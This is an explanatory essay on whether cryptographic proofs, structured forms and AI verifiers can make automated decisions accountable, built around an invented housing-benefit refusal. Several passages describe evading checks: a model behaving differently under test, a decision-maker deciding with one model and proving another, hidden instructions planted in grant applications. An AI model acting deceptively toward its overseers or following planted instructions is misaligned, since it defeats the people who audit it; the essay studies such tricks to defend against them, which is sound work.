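# When an explanation only a machine can check counts as accountability

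## What is an explanation addressed to a machine, and what is accountability?

Public bodies and companies use software to decide who gets a benefit, a loan or a visa, and which posts stay up on a website. The law often requires them to explain these decisions, and an explanation has usually meant words for another person to read. Some decisions now come with a cryptographic proof, a form full of codes, or a long record of an AI model's reasoning, which a program accepts or rejects and no person reads. Whether such an account can serve the purposes that explanations serve in law and government depends on what those purposes are and on exactly what the program tests.

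### Accounts for people and accounts for machines

Engineers who build explainable systems define an explanation by its effect on people. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares four earlier definitions and combines them into one: an explanation is a piece of information that contributes to someone's understanding of some matter, in a given context and for a given goal. The "someone" stands for a target group with its own background knowledge. The paper's running example is a smart coffee machine, whose owner and maintenance worker belong to different groups. A fault code may explain a breakdown to the maintenance worker but not to the owner.

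A machine-checkable explanation is an account of a decision that software can test but people cannot usefully read. It does not meet the definition above, because it can succeed without helping anyone understand anything. It is an explanation only in the looser sense that the decision-maker gives it when asked for an account.

*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes accounts of this kind for AI agents, which are programs that take actions such as booking a flight or approving an invoice. The designer writes a policy as a logical formula. A translation turns the formula into a polynomial that equals zero exactly when the action complies, and a short cryptographic proof then shows that the value is zero. Whoever receives the certificate doesn't need to trust the agent or repeat its computation, though a person who opened the file would see only numbers.

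Such an account must include the steps that support an answer, as one of Gabbay's toy cases shows. To certify that 2² = 4, the prover (the party that wants its claim accepted) supplies a table in which each result points to the earlier result it depends on. The entry 2² = 4 points to 2¹ = 2, which points to 2⁰ = 1. A table with only the entry 2² = 4 fails, although the entry is correct. The check tests the evidence for a claim, so a true claim with a missing step fails just as a false one does.

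### An invented case

Suppose Ms A rents a flat and applies to her council for housing benefit, a payment towards the rent of people on low incomes. The council's software uses a record of her household, income, savings and rent, and refuses the claim. The letter she receives gives the result and a link to a file, but no reasons in words. The file contains a cryptographic proof, of a type described in the next section, that the refusal follows from applying the council's rule to her record. The council fixed the rule in advance but keeps it secret for fear of fraud. It has published the program that checks the proof. Ms A's nephew downloads this program and runs it on the file, and the program prints "accepted".

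Suppose also that the record still lists a lodger who moved out in the spring. The rule counts his payments as Ms A's income, and without them she would qualify. Neither she nor anyone at the council has noticed the error.

### Three receivers

The nephew ran a machine verifier, which is software that accepts or rejects an account of a decision without any person reading it. There are three quite different kinds of machine verifier, and treating them alike causes much confusion.

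The council's program is a fixed checker, which follows a known, unchanging procedure. Another example is Lean, which checks whether each step of a mathematical proof follows from the steps before it. Ms A, the council and a judge can all run the same checker on the same file and get the same result, so none of them has to trust another's report of it. But a checker that accepts the council's proof has tested only one formal statement about a rule and a record, and Gabbay notes that a certificate does not prove that the formal specification is the right one.

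A database that accepts forms in a set format tests much less. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give reasons when they remove or restrict what users post, and to send those reasons to a public database. The front page of the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* reports about 3.8 billion of these statements over six months from 367 active platforms, with 43% of decisions fully automated. According to the Commission's technical guide for platforms, *API and Schema*, the database returns an error and records nothing if a compulsory field is empty or holds a value that is not on the permitted list. One compulsory field is for the facts behind the decision. In the guide's sample submission, this field contains only the words "facts about the decision", and the database creates the entry. The software checks whether the form is complete and in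 the right format, but not whether its statements are true.

An AI verifier is a trained model, such as a language model that judges another model's work. It can process material that no fixed checker could, like a page of prose about why a tenancy looks like a sham. But its verdict comes from training, and nobody can read the procedure it followed the way they can read a proof checker's code.

Real systems combine these parts. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2025), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, tested the notices that Californian counties send when they grant, refuse or end food assistance. A language model translated the regulations and the county's stated reason into logical formulas. A solver, a fixed program that checks whether formulas can all be true together, then compared them with the facts of the case. In one case, San Diego County had ended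 the benefits of a person living alone because their gross income of $2,678.41 was over the $2,082.00 limit. The solver found this reason consistent with the regulation. When the researchers changed the outcome to "eligible" but kept the reason, the solver reported a contradiction and identified the regulation concerned.

They ran 50 cases both ways and report an accuracy of about 98%, although real notices presumably contain subtler errors than a reversed outcome. A contradiction in this system means that the justification fails, but the decision may still be right for some other reason. The notices are also in plain English, so the claimant, unlike Ms A, can read the same account that the solver tests.

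### Soundness and completeness

Computer scientists describe a verifier's reliability with two properties from the theory of interactive proofs. V stands for the verifier, x for the claim and P for the prover.

Completeness: if x is true and P is honest, then Pr[V accepts x] ≥ 1 − c.

Soundness: if x is false, then for every prover P*, honest or not, Pr[V accepts x] ≤ s.

Here Pr means probability, and c and s are small numbers, with c often zero. A complete verifier accepts true claims when the prover is honest, and a sound verifier rarely or never accepts false claims, whatever the prover does. In Ms A's case, soundness protects her by stopping a council that broke its rule from proving that it followed the rule, while completeness protects an honest council from having a proper decision thrown out.

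Soundness must hold "for every prover," including one who has studied the verifier and is trying to fool it. For the short proofs common in cryptography, "every" usually means every prover with a feasible amount of computing power. Designers can often make s as small as they like. If a false claim passes a single check with random challenges half the time, it passes forty independent checks with probability 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion.

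For AI verifiers researchers usually measure something weaker. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of the verifiers that developers use when they train language models, and recorded two rates:

ρ⁺ = P(accept | the answer is wrong)

ρ⁻ = P(reject | the answer is right)

On MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker accepted none of the wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of the right ones. A language model accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the right ones. Accepting a wrong answer is a failure of soundness, and rejecting a right one is a failure of completeness. These rates are averages over the answers the researchers happened to collect. A prover who searches for wrong answers that the verifier accepts may succeed far more often than the average, so even a very low rate of accepting wrong answers (ρ⁺) does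 not establish soundness.

### Accountability as a relation

Ms A can learn from a sound checker that the council did what it claims in its proof, but this doesn't settle whether the council has accounted to her. Much of the writing on automated decisions approaches that question through Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, complained that "accountability" had become a word for good government in general, and proposed a narrow meaning. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, uses much the same definition, and *No One to Blame* (2026) quotes Bovens's definition in discussing AI agents.

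On this definition, accountability is a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor is the person or organisation whose conduct is in question. For Ms A's claim, the actor is the council, though a supplier wrote the software and an official chose the rule. Bovens warns that when many people are involved, outsiders often cannot tell who did what. The forum is the person or body to whom the actor owes an account. Bovens lists at least five kinds: political (such as parliaments), legal (courts), administrative (such as auditors and ombudsmen), professional (peers) and social (such as clients and interest groups). He is unsure how far social forums qualify, because they often have no power to judge or punish.

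The actor must first inform the forum about its conduct, and explain and justify that conduct where something has gone wrong. The forum can then ask whether the information is adequate and whether the conduct was legitimate, and it can pass judgment. Finally, the actor may face consequences, which range from a fine to a ruined reputation. These need not come from the forum. For example, an ombudsman usually cannot enforce a finding, but a parliament can press a minister to act on it. Bovens treats the possibility of consequences as essential, because without it the actor is merely supplying information. For the same reason, he denies that transparency amounts to accountability. A council could, for instance, publish every proof it made without any forum taking an interest.

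At the first stage, software can produce the account, deliver it and protect it from later changes. At the second stage, a fixed checker answers only one question, which its designer wrote in advance, so the nephew cannot use it to find out whether the record includes a lodger. An AI verifier could generate new questions, and *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) considers software agents that would demand accounts from one another as well as give them. But software lacks the standing to compel an answer, which comes from a statute, a contract or an office.

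Judgment also divides into a part that a program can do and a part that requires authority. A program can judge whether a proof is valid better than any judge can. But "the council should not keep this rule secret" is a judgment on conduct, and if an AI model produced it, it would bind nobody until a body with authority gave it effect. A program can impose consequences, such as blocking a payment or refusing an entry, but only because someone with authority decided that a rejection should have that result. Gabbay's certificates are meant to work as a gate of this kind, before an agent acts. Bovens would call such a gate control rather than accountability, because in his scheme an actor accounts for its conduct after the fact.

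*The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* (Lechterman, 2021) argues that the main job of accountability is to verify compliance with standards people have already settled, and that it cannot determine what those standards should be. If that is right, the checker deserves a larger role, because a fixed checker does this central task very well wherever the standard is precise enough to write down. Lechterman also warns that an institution can be accountable to one party and not to another. His example is the World Bank, which answers well to the governments that authorise it and badly to the people its projects affect. The council's proof could likewise satisfy an auditor without helping Ms A.

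In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) conclude from Bovens that the right content and format for an account depend on the forum that will use it. They doubt that the public should have to understand and evaluate the models used to make decisions about them, and want records that let overseers review the whole process, including the human choices around the software. Their view weakens the case for sending Ms A any technical explanation. It also does little to help the council, because the council's proof covers one step of the process and leaves out how the lodger got into the record.

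### What explanations are for

Judging whether a machine-checkable explanation is good enough requires knowing what people want from explanations. The English Court of Appeal considered this in 2017, after a council approved a football stadium on protected land against its own planning officer's advice and gave no reasons. A legal commentary on the case, Public Law for Everyone's *Oakley v South Cambridgeshire District Council* (2017), quotes Lord Justice Elias's list of the benefits of giving reasons: it focuses the decision-maker's mind, promotes public confidence, helps those affected to consider whether the decision was lawful and to seek review, and respects the individual's interest in understanding the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) starts from the person affected, who may want to understand a decision, contest it, or alter it by changing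 something about their situation. Bovens adds that accountability lets citizens control officials, checks abuses of power, and makes administrations learn from their mistakes. Together, these sources give six purposes.

1. An explanation lets a person understand the decision. Ms A wants to know why the council refused her, and what would have to change for the answer to be yes.
2. It lets a person contest the decision. Contestability is the practical ability to challenge a decision and have it changed if it is wrong, and for Ms A it depends on finding out about the lodger.
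3. It lets a court review the decision. A judge needs to see whether the council applied the law correctly and considered what the law told it to consider.
4. It disciplines the decision-maker. An official who must give reasons has a motive to think before deciding, even if nobody ever reads them.
5. It helps to find errors. If the council's records keep departed lodgers for months, Ms A is unlikely to be the only claimant affected.
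6. It justifies power to the public. Residents who will never claim housing benefit still have an interest in how the council treats those who do.

Only the first of these has understanding as its goal. The other five need someone to understand only as a means, if at all, so software might be able to achieve the same results another way. Some philosophers argue that people are owed reasons they can understand, regardless of what else those reasons achieve. Their argument would hold even if software could serve all five.

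## How can a decision-maker prove it followed its rule without showing the rule?

The council that refused Ms A in the invented case wants to show that it followed its rule while keeping the rule secret. It therefore can't use the natural method, which is to publish the rule and let people apply it for themselves. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016) argued in *Accountable Algorithms* that a decision-maker can show it followed a rule without publishing it, and set out the method the council copied.

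The goal of "Accountable Algorithms" is procedural regularity, which requires a decision-maker to use the same rule for every case and to record that rule before it knows who the applicants are. The paper traces the idea to the American requirement of due process, under which rules must be general and not made for one person. Anyone who has the rule and the inputs must be able to reproduce each decision, and if the process involves chance, no interested party may control the random choices. The standard is modest, and the paper acknowledges that a council that applied a foolish rule evenly would meet it.

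### Why not publish the code?

Legal writers on automated decisions had mostly asked for transparency, and the most obvious way to provide it is to publish the source code. Kroll and colleagues argue that publishing the code is neither sufficient nor necessary for oversight.

Disclosing the code is not sufficient because most people cannot read it, and even experts often fail to predict from it what a program will do. By Rice's theorem (1953), no procedure can establish, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property. Where software has learned its rule from data, the code shows how it learned the rule but not the rule itself. Even if the program were perfectly clear, Ms A would still not know whether the council ran it on her claim.

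The main example is the lottery through which the United States grants 50,000 visas a year to people from underrepresented countries. The software appears to take its random numbers from the operating system, so a second run would produce different winners, and reading the code could not show that the announced winners came from it. Some applicants suspect that the government picks its favourites. In the lottery for the 2012 visas, programming errors at first produced wrong results.

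They argue that disclosure is unnecessary because overseers need evidence about particular properties of a decision, and cryptography can supply that evidence while the code stays secret. Secrecy may be justified, since publishing a rule for choosing tax audits would help tax cheats, and a full record of a decision may contain private data. This half of the argument is easier to dispute because it works only for properties that someone can state precisely, such as procedural regularity. A resident who wants to know whether the council's rule is good must still see the rule or rely on somebody who has.

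### Sealed envelopes

The method starts with a commitment, a published value that binds its maker to a hidden file. Kroll and colleagues compare it to a document in a sealed envelope. One common way to make a commitment uses a hash function H, a public procedure that turns any file into a short, random-looking value. The council takes its rule m, adds a long random number r, and publishes

c = H(r, m)

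in a place that fixes the date, such as a newspaper. To open the commitment later, it reveals r and m, and anyone can recompute the hash. The commitment is binding, because nobody can feasibly find a different file and number that give the same c. It is also hiding, because c reveals nothing useful about m. The random number matters here. Without it, an outsider who guessed that the rule was one of a thousand possible income limits could hash all thousand and look for the match.

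A commitment alone doesn't stop the council from publishing a meaningless value or later claiming to have lost r, and outsiders would discover this only when a court asked it to open the commitment. The court could then assume that the missing file would have hurt the council's case, but the authors prefer to prevent the problem with a second tool.

### Proving without opening

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. In the textbook example, which Kroll and colleagues repeat, two millionaires want to know which of them is richer, and so should pay for lunch, without saying how much money they have.

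Suppose Ms A and her neighbour Mr B want to know whether the council applied the same weekly income limit to both of them. The limit is £350, and the council will not reveal it. All the arithmetic wraps round at 1,000, like a clock with a thousand hours. For each person the council splits the limit at random into a left part and a right part:

Ms A: 350 = 812 + 538

Mr B: 350 = 127 + 223

(812 and 538 add up to 1,350, which wraps round to 350.) The council commits to the four parts separately and announces one number, 685, which is the difference between the left parts (812 − 127). If the two limits are equal, the right parts must differ by the same amount in the other direction. Here they do, because 223 − 538 is −315, which wraps round to 685. Ms A then tosses a coin to decide whether the council must open both left parts or both right parts, and she checks whether their difference matches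 the announced number.

Had the council used a limit of £300 for Mr B, his right part would have been 173 and the right difference 635. No single announced number could match both differences, so the coin toss would expose the council at least half the time. An honest council always passes. Whichever pair Ms A sees, the two numbers are random and fit any limit from 0 to 999, so she learns nothing about the £350. Real protocols repeat such exchanges, with further checks that link the repeats, until a cheat is almost certain to be caught.

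To get from this to the file that Ms A's nephew checked takes two more ideas, which Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, explain. One is to replace the coin with a hash of everything the prover has sent so far. The prover cannot usefully steer the hash, so no live questioner is necessary and the whole exchange fits in a file that anyone can check later. The other is to rewrite a computation as a long series of additions and multiplications that wrap round at a large prime number. Any computation allows this, so a proof can cover a whole rule and not just one equality. The claim then has the form

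C(x, w) = y

where C is the computation, x the public input, w the secret input and y the public output. For Ms A, w contains the rule and her record, x contains the commitments to them, and y is the refusal.

### Ms A's refusal, step by step

Kroll and colleagues combine the two tools. The decision-maker makes three commitments: A to the rule, B to the input in a particular case and C to the decision. A zero-knowledge proof then shows that applying the rule in A to the input in B gives the decision in C.

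1. In April, before anyone applies, the council publishes A in the local newspaper.
2. In October Ms A applies, and the council commits to her record, which gives B.
3. Its software applies the rule to the record and refuses the claim, and the council commits to the refusal, which gives C.
4. The software produces the proof, and the council sends it to her with the three commitments.
5. Her nephew runs the checker. He also compares A with the value in the newspaper and with the value in Mr B's file.

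The comparison in the last step takes a few seconds, and much of the protection depends on it. If all the values of A match, the council did not write the rule after seeing her claim or keep a harsher one for her. The proof also shows that the rule produces the refusal. If the case goes to court, the judge can order the council to open A and can confirm that the rule it discloses is the one from April. The proof does not show that the record, which still includes the lodger, is true or that the rule is well chosen.

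The council could help Ms A more by giving her the random number for B, which would let her see exactly which record the proof used. It can open each commitment separately, and its reason for secrecy covers the rule, not her own record. In the invented case, the council did not do this, and the mathematics does not require it to.

A secret rule might also single her out, say by refusing anyone of her age on her street. An early commitment makes this harder, but a council that expected her claim could still do it. The proposed remedy is a second, public program that checks whether the rule has a stated property, together with a zero-knowledge proof that the rule passes. The property might be that the rule never reads a claimant's street, or that changing the claimant's sex would not change the result. Somebody has to think of each property and define it exactly.

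For the visa lottery, the paper adds a seed, a starting number from which the software derives all its random choices. The government would combine a number it had committed to long before with numbers drawn at a public ceremony, so that neither source alone could determine the winners. The paper acknowledges that officials could still enter invented applicants and give the winning places to people of their choice, and that preventing this requires further techniques from electronic voting. It also warns that designers must build all this in from the start, because adding it later cannot fix a badly designed system.

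### Proofs compared with spot checks

Auditors usually rely on samples. Suppose the council made 10,000 decisions last year and broke its own rule in 1% of them. If an auditor checks 300 decisions at random, the chance of finding no violations is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. That is good enough for an auditor who wants to know whether the department generally follows its rule.

Checking a sample of decisions does very little for Ms A. If the council broke the rule only in her case, a sample of 300 would have only a 3% chance of including her. Every decision comes with a proof, so the chance of exposing a violation does not depend on how rare violations are.

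But sampling lets an auditor check the records against outside information. An auditor with 300 files can telephone 300 claimants and ask who lives with them. The two methods work better together, because once proofs have shown that the rule was applied correctly in all 10,000 cases, the auditor can spend the time checking whether the records are right.

### One model to decide, another to explain

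So far Ms A has a guarantee but no reasons. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) applies the same tools to cases where the decision-maker gives reasons but the recipient cannot trust them. In its example, a bank uses a confidential model to help it refuse a loan, and has a motive to send an explanation that the applicant cannot use to prove discrimination. Since no outsider sees the model, the bank can decide with one model and derive the explanation from a less discriminatory one. It can also swap models for particular customers or after an audit, or adjust the settings of the explanation method until a discriminatory refusal looks harmless.

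The explanations come from LIME, a popular method that needs only a model's answers and explains one decision at a time. LIME generates variants of the applicant, each with slightly different data, and records what the model decides for each. It then looks for a simple weighted sum of the applicant's features that imitates those decisions, by choosing the weights w that minimise

Σ πᵢ (f(zᵢ) − w·zᵢ)² + ‖w‖₁

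Here zᵢ is a variant, f(zᵢ) is the model's decision on it, and πᵢ is larger for variants closer to the real applicant. The last term adds up the sizes of the weights, which pushes unimportant ones to zero. The explanation lists the few features with the largest weights, such as income and length of employment.

Proof systems handle additions and multiplications well but most other operations badly, so Yadav and colleagues had to alter LIME. They generate the variants with a hash function. Its key combines a number the bank committed to beforehand with a number from the customer, so the bank cannot pick convenient variants. The closeness πᵢ involves an exponential, which they replace with a table lookup. Finding the best weights inside a proof would be very slow, so the bank finds them outside it and proves only that the result comes within a small tolerance of the best possible value.

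They also built a version of LIME called BorderLIME for applicants far from the line between yes and no. Every variant of such an applicant may get the same answer, which leaves LIME with nothing to explain. BorderLIME moves away from the applicant in several random directions until the decision flips, then explains the model at the nearest flip point it finds.

The tests used small models: two-layer neural networks with 16 units in each layer, and random forests (sets of decision trees) with five or six trees. The three public data sets covered income and credit, with 14 to 23 features per person. To measure fidelity, the researchers drew 1,000 points around an applicant and counted how often the weighted sum gave the same decision as the model. They compared four versions of LIME, using two ways of drawing variants, each with and without the closeness weighting. The fidelity scores, which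 the paper gives as charts, differed little and had overlapping error bars, so the versions that need less computation seem to lose little fidelity. BorderLIME matched standard LIME and sometimes did better. Fidelity rose in all cases when they used 5,000 variants instead of 300.

For the neural networks, a proof of a standard LIME explanation took at most about 1.5 minutes to produce on a server with 64 processors and at most 0.12 seconds to check, and was at most 13 kilobytes. A BorderLIME proof took 4.85 minutes, compared with 1.17 for the matching standard version. For random forests, the times were 8.46 and 2.02 minutes. Increasing the number of layers in a model from two to 40 raised the time needed to prove the model's own answers from 42 to 319 seconds.

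The customer can read a list of features and leave the proof to software, but the proof shows only that the bank ran LIME correctly on the model it committed to. LIME approximates the model near one point, and the approximation can be poor even when LIME runs correctly, so fidelity had to be measured separately. Yadav and colleagues also assume that the bank trained its model honestly. A bank could train a single model to make biased decisions and produce innocent-looking explanations, and every proof would still pass.

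They suggest that a proof of training could prevent this. Such proofs now work for language models of a useful size. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of 15.7 to 130.6 seconds for models of 0.125 to 13 billion parameters, with a challenge of 512 tokens (word fragments). A training run uses far more text than that. Someone would also still have to read the training procedure and notice that it rewards innocent explanations.

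### Auditors and chip makers

Scaramuzza and colleagues designed ZKMLOps, a framework that makes zero-knowledge proofs a routine part of running a model. In their worked example, an auditing company asks a bank to show that its credit-risk scores come from the approved model. The bank's engineers choose a type of proof and record their reasons. The software then guides them through setup, exchanging a verification key, and generating and verifying the proof. The audit ends with the result "compliant" or "non compliant". The auditor receives the key and the proof but never sees the model.

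Their measurements, on standard small networks rather than a real credit model, show that the time needed to produce a proof depends heavily on the proof system. For LeNet5, a small image-recognition network, one system took 0.33 seconds and another took 66 seconds. For a simpler image network, a third system took about 43 minutes, while other systems took between 0.8 and 1.4 seconds. Checking the proof took well under a second in every case.

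The paper cites Volkswagen as a warning about claims that nobody can verify. The company's engine software detected laboratory tests and cut emissions only while they lasted. The case also shows a limit of the method. A proof that each car ran the declared program would have passed, because the cars ran a single program that behaved differently under test.

Instead of using proofs, a decision-maker can rely on trusted hardware. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes this for public agencies that use a language model to score grant applications before a human panel decides. The agency hides its scoring guide so that applicants cannot tailor their applications to the model. The model runs in a trusted execution environment, a region of the processor that even the machine's operator cannot read or alter. At the start, in a step called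 remote attestation, the processor computes a hash of the model, the scoring guide, the instructions and the software, and signs it with a key that the chip maker vouches for. Outsiders can compare the signed hash with a list that the agency published when it adopted its policy.

The system also hashes the application before and after a cleaning step that looks for hidden instructions to the model, such as white text on a white page. These hashes, a timestamp and the signed scores make up what Bicakci calls an attested evaluation bundle. Anyone who holds the bundle can confirm that the approved model and guide scored the application as submitted, and that nobody changed the scores afterwards.

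This is close to procedural regularity by other means, and it has similar limits. The bundle does not show that the model is unbiased or that the guide is sensible. Unlike a zero-knowledge proof, it also requires trusting that the chip maker protects its keys and that the processor has no undiscovered flaws. Someone must also maintain the list of approved hashes, and Bicakci points out that the agency has a conflict of interest if it does this itself. The proposal is a design and includes no measurements of speed or cost.

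### What proofs cost in late 2026

Computing time is hardly an obstacle for a rule like the council's, which is about a page of arithmetic. If proving that a decision followed the rule takes no longer than the half-second that Scaramuzza and colleagues measured for their simplest network, 10,000 decisions would take one modest computer under an hour and a half. Adding a proven LIME explanation to each decision, at 1.17 minutes apiece, would take a larger server about eight days.

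Bicakci preferred hardware because proofs for language models with tens of billions of parameters looked "computationally prohibitive" in April 2026, and *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) still gives close to 15 minutes for proving one pass through a model with 13 billion. In November, Solberg (2026) reported in *Sable* that proving a 32-billion-parameter model's work on 4,096 tokens took 92.5 seconds on a single graphics processor and cost 6.4 cents. Producing the proof took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core. A council that used this model to read 10,000 claims of that length would pay about $640 for the proofs.

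These proofs are not zero-knowledge, however. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 of them would reveal a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), so the council would give away a secret model within two years. The system suits models whose weights are already public.

The largest model with practical proofs is Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for any one token. The AI company Anthropic built the proof system, FlashProve, and its proofs hide the model's weights. According to Solberg, FlashProve handles about 111 tokens a second on one high-end graphics processor, in stretches of 1,024 tokens, and each proof takes up 18.8 megabytes. Song (2026) reports in *FlashProve-Next* that proving takes 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary installation needs to read the same text. By default, a FlashProve proof covers one token, the model's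 top choice after the given text, which would be enough for a one-word decision but not for a page of reasons.

Both systems prove something slightly different from what providers normally run. Language models calculate with rounded decimals, and the results vary with the hardware and how the machine groups its work. A proof needs exact whole numbers, so the engineers replace the model with a whole-number version. Solberg's version picks the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a test text. A council that made its decisions with the whole-number version would have a valid proof of them. If it decided with the original but proved the whole-number version, it would again be using one model to decide and another to account for the decision.

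Song leaves the model as it is, so it needs no substitute. The provider commits to a record of the whole computation, then proves only randomly chosen pieces of it, within a tolerance for rounding. As with the auditor's sample, if a fraction σ of the computation is bad, k random pieces expose it with probability 1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ. A cheating provider could retry until it got a favorable draw, so k has to be large. With the default of 315 pieces, a provider can skip just under half of the computation and still pass. Cutting that share to a tenth takes 2,073 pieces and about 6.6 times as much work to prove.

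## What does a valid proof leave unproved?

However easy proofs become to produce, the council's proof shows only that the rule the council committed to gives a refusal when applied to the record it holds. Ms A wants to know whether she should have got the money. For that, she would also need to know that the record is true, that the formula matches what people meant, that the rule is lawful and justified, and that the program that printed "accepted" works.

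### A valid proof about a false record

Ms A's proof is valid even though her lodger has moved out, and a record can be wrong in worse ways. Suppose the council also holds a file on another woman with Ms A's name, and a clerk has attached that woman's salary to Ms A's claim. If the council commits to this record and the software applies the rule to it, the proof is still valid, and the commitment protects the wrong salary from tampering as well as it would have protected the right one.

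The council could ask employers to use a cryptographic key to sign the figures they supply, and the proof could include a check of the signature. This would rule out figures that the council invented, but not the other woman's salary, which would carry a valid signature from her employer.

Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues (2020), in *Contestable Black Boxes*, conclude that anyone examining a disputed decision needs a record of the inputs and of the "state of the world" when the software made it. Their example is an airline's pricing program, where the airline's own systems can log when the cheap seats sold out. They expect their method to work best where the rules concern the software's own behaviour and depend little on the outside world. Housing benefit rules depend largely on facts outside the software, such as who sleeps in Ms A's spare room, which no system logs.

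### The specification gap

The specification gap is the difference between the formal statement a prover proved and what people wanted to know. Suppose the council meant its £350 limit to apply to a claimant's usual weekly income, but the programmer wrote a formula that adds up all payments in the seven days before the claim. Ms A's neighbour Mr B earns £1,200 a month, or about £277 a week, which is under the limit. If he applies just after payday, the formula counts £1,200 and the software refuses him with a valid proof. If he applies a week later, the formula counts zero, and the proof that he is under the limit is also valid.

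The gap can arise without a mistake. The airline in *Contestable Black Boxes* had to keep its prices "comparable to previous years' prices". The paper suggests a norm that software could test, requiring prices to be within 30% of the average for the same price tier, route and day over the previous five years. Somebody has to choose the 30% and the five years, because the original phrase specifies neither.

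The gap can be large even in mathematics, where people define their terms with unusual care and already accept machine-checked proofs. Mathematicians had this problem long before computers. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) recall Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F count the corners, edges and faces. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a cubical hollow inside gives 4. Mathematicians took another century to settle on a definition that excludes such shapes.

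A proof checker does not remove the difficulty. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives this attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but the statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This error would come to light because nobody could complete a proof, but an error that made the statement too easy to prove would go unnoticed.

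A subtler case comes from the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, puts that project at about 20 years of human work. The theorem bounds the density of a packing inside a ball of radius r by

π/√18 + c/r

Kallel and El Louadi (2026) report in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* that the checked statement lets the constant c differ between packings, although the intended statement has a single c for all packings. The classical conjecture still follows, because c/r shrinks to zero for each packing as r grows. The checker could not have revealed the difference, since both versions are legitimate statements.

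### What mathematicians still have to read

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems. About 45% came with some Lean code, according to Xena, though DeMillo and Lipton count only 162 machine-verified papers. The company withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A sign error had broken the argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three had Lean code. A proof checker catches this sort of error, so the episode counts in favour of machine checking.

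The presence of code can still mislead. Xena counts 290 theorems with Lean code, but for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper concerns Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a 1960 question in algebra, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more. The checker does not compare the statement in the code with the paper's theorem, so a reader has to do that to find the difference.

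Later that month the company Axiom Math finished checking the classification of finite simple groups, the complete list of building blocks for finite systems of symmetries. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that its staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of Lean. Most of the errors they found in the published arguments were minor, such as misprints, wrong table entries and missing conditions. But 34 departures from the published record were noteworthy, and the largest concerned a key step, the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, writes that the published proof was wrong but the theorem is true. Axiom proved it with a different argument.

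Nobody needs to read the 43.1 million lines to trust that the conclusion follows. Someone does need to read the conclusion. It relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the 26 exceptional "sporadic" groups, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the latter carefully. The best evidence that they are right, the post argues, is that the proof went through. If the definition of one sporadic group described something else, the real group would be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and no proof would exist. (A definition that let extra groups onto the list would escape this test.)

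Ms A's council gets no such help from its proof, because whatever formula the programmer writes, the council can always prove what answer that formula gives for a record.

The formal statement that people must still read after Lean accepts a proof may be short and still require a rare expert. In August 2026 OpenAI released ten results, each with Lean code, and Kallel and El Louadi measured the files. The proofs took up 20.6 megabytes and the statements only 55.6 kilobytes, but the statements contained 218 definitions written for the purpose instead of taken from Lean's shared library. One result was a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns certain infinite groups. Within a day a critic objected that the groups in it lacked a property the conjecture requires. The formal statement includes that property, so Lean's acceptance of the proof shows that the groups have it,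 provided the definitions are right. Checking the definitions means reading 223 lines, which requires specialist knowledge of both Lean and the mathematics. Four weeks later, no specialist had done so, as far as the public record showed.

Mathematicians publish the statement for people to read and let a machine check the proof, whereas the council publishes the proof and hides the rule. If the rule were public, a welfare lawyer could probably read its page of arithmetic in an afternoon and notice how it affects people who are paid monthly.

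Kallel and El Louadi, drawing on the philosopher James Fetzer (1988), argue that software could not compare the formula with the regulation, even in principle. A mechanical comparison needs both sides in formal language, so somebody must first translate the regulation, and the question becomes whether that translation is right. This shows that no fixed checker can establish that the formula matches the regulation, but not that the final judgment must be human. An AI verifier can compare a formula with a paragraph of English much as a lawyer does, though its verdict is an opinion that may be wrong, not a proof.

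### A rule can be exactly what the council meant and still be unlawful

Even if the formula matches the council's intention exactly, the council's rule may be unlawful. Suppose a statute requires councils to ignore the first £20 a week from a lodger, but this council chose to count the full amount. Every refusal that depends on that £20 would then be unlawful despite having a valid proof.

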